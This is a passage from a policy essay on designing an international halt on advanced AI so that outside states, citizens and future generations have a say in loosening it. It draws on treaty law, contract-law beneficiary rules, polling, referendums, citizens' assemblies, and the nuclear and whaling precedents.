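Treaty law gives outsiders some protection but no general vote. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the outsider to accept an obligation expressly and in writing, so A and B cannot legally bind C to a cap by agreeing on it between themselves. Rights are easier to create. Under Article 36, a treaty can give a right to one outside state, a group of states or all states if its members intend it to, and outsiders are presumed to agree unless they indicate otherwise.

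Under Article 37, the members may not later revoke or change such a right without the outsider's consent if it is clear that they intended to require that consent. A and B could therefore promise in the treaty that neither will exempt itself from the cap, and add that they cannot withdraw this promise without C's agreement. C could then veto exemptions from the cap but no other revisions, so A and B would give up only part of their joint right to revise the treaty.

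A state's right under a treaty can survive a later deal between other states, as a 1932 court ruling shows. Treaties of 1815 and 1816 had kept customs posts away from Geneva so that the city could trade freely with the surrounding countryside. After the First World War, France argued that the Treaty of Versailles had ended this arrangement. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Switzerland, which was not a party to Versailles. But the Court also warned against lightly presuming that a treaty clause that helps an outside state gives it an actual right. Drafters of an AI agreement who wanted to protect an outside state would have to say so plainly.

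Giving this protection to every outside state separately would let close to 200 governments each block a loosening. A right to payment would avoid that. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, resuming development reduces C's expected payoff from 3 to 2.475, while A and B each rise from 3 to 3.9. A and B could pay C the 0.525 it loses and still gain about 1.3 between them, and C could not hold out for more. With four outsiders like C, the payments would total 2.1, which is more than the 1.8 that A and B gain, so A and B would do better to keep the halt. A and B would have to pay in advance, since nobody could collect after a catastrophe. The states would also argue about the size of the risk.

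American contract law handles a similar problem when two people make a contract for the benefit of a third. Casebriefs, a website that summarises court cases, describes *Olson v. Etheridge*, an Illinois case from 1997. Karen Olson and others sold a business to buyers who were to pay in instalments. One buyer, Dean Etheridge, later sold half his shares to another buyer, August Engelhaupt, who promised in return to take over half of Etheridge's debt to the sellers. Etheridge, Engelhaupt and a bank then made a settlement that released Engelhaupt. The sellers sued him for $76,500, claiming that his promise was for their benefit.

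Under the old Illinois rule, the sellers' right became fixed as soon as Engelhaupt made the promise. The court replaced it with the rule in section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. Unless the contract makes the benefit irrevocable, the two parties can change or cancel the benefit together until the beneficiary materially changes position in justified reliance on the promise, sues on it, or assents to it at either party's request. The court sent the case back to establish the facts.

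Article 37 of the Vienna Convention makes a beneficiary's protection depend on what the members intended when they created the right, but section 311 also takes into account whether the beneficiary later relied on it. Suppose that C closes its own programme for advanced AI because it trusts A and B to keep theirs closed. Under a rule like section 311, A and B could not then cancel C's right without its consent. Drafters could write such a rule into a halt, giving a veto over loosening to any state that gave up its largest chip clusters. This veto would be hard to capture cheaply, and far fewer than 200 states would have one.

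Powerful states might refuse the rule. *14.3 Third-Party Beneficiaries*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of life insurance, where standard policies let the policyholder replace the beneficiary at any time, so the beneficiary's right never becomes fixed. A and B could reserve the same power in a treaty.

Human rights law gives the protection to people instead of states. In August 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. Later that year, the UN Human Rights Committee concluded in *General Comment 26 (61)* that no state may leave. It reasoned that the drafters must have omitted a general withdrawal clause on purpose, because they had let states withdraw from a complaints procedure within the covenant and from an optional protocol negotiated alongside it. It added that the covenant was not a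 temporary kind of treaty. The covenant's rights "belong to the people living in the territory", who keep them when the government changes or the country breaks up.

The Committee ruled out withdrawal by one state and left open whether all the parties could end the covenant together. The UN Secretary-General had told North Korea that it could leave only if every other party agreed, which implies that governments can revise the covenant jointly. The Committee's reasoning suggests that even unanimous agreement might not be enough, because governments can hardly release one another from a duty they owe to someone else. Courts give weight to the Committee's general comments, but the comments do not bind states.

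Drafters of a halt could not copy the covenant just by leaving out a withdrawal clause, because a halt they expect to lift one day is temporary by nature. They would have to state that people have a right to protection from systems above the cap until certain conditions are met. People would also need somewhere to complain. In October 1997 Jamaica gave notice that it was leaving the optional protocol, which lets individuals take complaints to the Committee. It remained bound by the covenant, but Jamaicans lost one way to enforce their rights under it.

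### When a government depends less on its public

Joint revision protects B's people only if B's government refuses changes that would hurt them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it always will. Governments look after their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States have funded schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders.

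A government would depend less on its citizens if AI systems did their work. If companies that use AI paid most of the taxes, the government would lose less by neglecting citizens' education and health. If AI ran much of the surveillance and policing, the government would have less to fear from protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to taxpayers. Elections might continue, but politicians could depend on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and for explanations of existing law.

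Suppose a revision to the cap is worth 2 to the people who run B's government, because it raises tax revenue, and −3 to B's public. If the government gives the public's interests a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1 − *w*, it refuses the revision when 3*w* is greater than 2(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* is above 0.4. A government that needs its citizens less may let *w* fall below 0.4. It would then consent to the revision, even though the rules that had protected its public were unchanged.

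A halt would probably slow gradual disempowerment, because weaker systems can replace fewer people, but governments and companies could still make more use of the systems they already have. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The group leaves gradual disempowerment out of the treaty's scope and says that a framework convention might cover it later.

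The comparison with oil states is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found the oil. The countries most likely to lead in AI also have old institutions, though China's do not include competitive elections. No state has yet replaced most of its taxpayers or soldiers with machines, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen.

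Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues from sociology that the scenario includes only feedbacks that make matters worse and omits those that would slow the process, such as protest, organised opposition and political conflict. The scenario describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without much resistance, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. He also thinks people will respond to what they expect AI to do, much as rumours about a bank can cause a run on it, and that the expectation alone may produce a sudden social break.

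Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this. They argued that people might not notice the process and coordinate to stop it, because companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence both politics and culture. They do discuss protest and revolution as checks on the state, but expect AI to weaken both. The dispute is mostly about timing. If the public reacts while governments still need its work and taxes, it can force them to refuse a bad revision. If it reacts later, Jedlička's conflict may still happen, but the public would have much less to bargain with. This favours settling the public's role when governments sign the halt, rather than when they want to loosen it.

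### Public support as a condition for lifting a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 call for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement.

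The Statement makes the ban hard to loosen because the ban stays in place if either condition is unmet. It defines neither condition. Scientific consensus may never arrive, since, as Jedlička notes, leading AI researchers already range from very optimistic to very pessimistic. The Statement also does not specify whose public must agree or how to measure its support.

Polls are the cheapest measure of public opinion, but their results depend heavily on the question. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted for the campaign between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which included what such systems could do, their enormous benefits and extreme risks, and the view of many researchers that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. Then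 64 per cent said either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should wait until it was safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds that only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible.

The 64 per cent includes 30 per cent who wanted no development, so about 34 per cent would accept development once it was safe. Another 16 per cent already supported development under current conditions, and the pollsters classed a further 16 per cent as ambiguous. If scientists reached a consensus and all three groups accepted development, support would be about 66 per cent. A 70 per cent threshold might therefore make the ban permanent, even if the drafters did not intend that.

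The poll's respondents rated each approach separately, and some supported policies that are hard to combine. About 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, so at least some supported both. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points covers only sampling error, not the effect of the wording.

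Later polls asked less about superintelligence and more about the speed of AI development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First ran for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. Given a choice between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and continuing, 48 per cent chose a pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent did not know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another poll, which found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right speed and 8 per cent too slowly.

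The answers are consistent with a public that is worried but undecided about remedies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in late October that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. These results do not show strong support for resuming development if a halt were in force today. But a government that wanted to keep a halt and one that wanted only a slowdown could each cite a majority.

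All these polls also surveyed only Americans. If public support is to restrain both members of the Council, someone has to measure it in China too, where people have reason to be careful about disagreeing with the government.

### Ways to give outsiders and citizens a say

Requiring legislatures to approve changes would need the fewest new institutions and procedures. At least in the United States, it would hinder tightening but protect the public rather well against loosening, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The senators of the 17 smallest states, home to about 7 per cent of Americans, could block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. A company that wanted an AI cap to erode could try to win over a similar minority to block every cut to the cap. A halt could therefore let cuts take effect without new approval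 and require a legislative vote only to raise the cap. China's National People's Congress has never voted down a bill put before it, so requiring its vote would add little protection there.

Referendums let citizens vote directly on a change, but they can also let a small country's voters block it for everyone else. In 2008 Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, which could not take effect unless every member state ratified it. Ireland had less than 1 per cent of the Union's population. The other governments gave it assurances on taxation, neutrality and its seat in the European Commission, and the Irish approved the treaty in 2009. A holdout wins concessions in the same way, by refusing consent that the others need, although many Irish voters had sincere objections.

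A public can also refuse something that experts consider safe. In 1978 Austrians voted very narrowly against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never produced nuclear power. Campaign spending can also sway a vote in companies' favor. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and similar companies spent about $200 million on a successful ballot measure in California that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. AI companies would have far more at stake in a vote to lift a halt. Neither the United States nor China has a procedure for a national referendum, so this proposal would need constitutional changes in the two countries that matter most.

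Citizens' assemblies are harder for companies to influence. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred or more people at random, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for a recommendation. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that abortion be widely available, and the next year voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. A company cannot lobby members before it knows who they are, and members do not have to worry about re-election. The main weakness is that the organising government usually controls the choice of experts and briefing papers.

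A randomly selected assembly can also differ from the public by chance. If 45 per cent of the public support raising a cap, an assembly of 150 people has about a one in ten chance of starting with a majority in favour. Requiring the support of 60 per cent of members reduces that chance to well below one in a thousand. An advisory assembly has no veto, which avoids deadlock but lets governments ignore it. France promised to pass on the proposals of its 2020 climate assembly unfiltered, then weakened or dropped many of them. For a halt, a reasonable compromise would be to let an assembly delay any loosening of the limits and force governments to vote again in public, but give it no power over cuts to the cap.

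Votes for states without advanced AI have better precedents. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty first ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties had to decide how to extend it. In 1995 the non-nuclear states agreed to make it permanent in return for promises that included a test ban treaty and efforts towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Three decades later that zone still does not exist, and the non-nuclear states can no longer withhold an extension to press for it. They would have kept this influence if the treaty had given them a vote on every loosening of its terms.

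The Statement on Superintelligence would require both scientific agreement and wider support before a ban on superintelligence could be lifted, and the whaling moratorium has worked similarly. The International Whaling Commission can change catch limits only with three-quarters of the votes cast, and a country can join whether or not it hunts whales. Many countries without whaling fleets joined in the years before 1982, when the Commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catches at zero. It also promised a review by 1990 based on the best scientific advice. Its scientists later developed a method for setting safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994, but it kept the moratorium.

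Both sides could influence the whaling votes. Opponents of whaling had encouraged new members to join, and in 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official said that Japan used aid to win support from smaller countries. Japan never got the three-quarters majority it needed, and in 2019 it left and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its departure did limited damage to the halt on whaling, but a halt on AI would end if China left because small states had outvoted it.

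The large powers would therefore have to keep their own vetoes, and the other states would vote as a group. Suppose a loosening needed the support of both Council members and two-thirds of 40 other states. If each of the 40 judged independently, supporting a sound proposal with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.5, the group would approve more than 99 per cent of sound proposals and only about 2 per cent of unsound ones. No single state among the 40 could block a change to extract concessions, and a company or government that wanted to block a sound loosening would have to win over 14 of them. The protection would be much weaker if states voted in blocs or depended on American or Chinese aid. Even then, a group vote should work better than no vote at all, because A and B would have to persuade or pay many governments to pass a collusive revision.

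Future people cannot vote, so their interests need a trustee. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand time to examine bills, but it did not appoint a successor when the first five-year term ended. Hungary set up an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office, with reduced powers, in 2012. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner who can only make recommendations, though public bodies must publish their reasons if they do not follow them. The Welsh office is the weakest of the three and has lasted longest, and a trustee strong enough to obstruct A and B would probably need protection from both.

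A trustee for future people has to guess what they would want. They would benefit from new medicines too, but a ten-year delay would harm them far less than a catastrophe that prevents them from existing, so most trustees would probably lean towards caution. If trustees had a veto, one cautious trustee could block a response to an outsider's breakout, and one controlled by an interested party could approve a reckless loosening and make it look respectable. A right to delay a loosening for six months and demand published reasons is much less risky. A trustee could also have the right, without a veto, to propose a tighter cap and make the members vote on it in public, which would help when every voting government benefits from leaving the cap alone.
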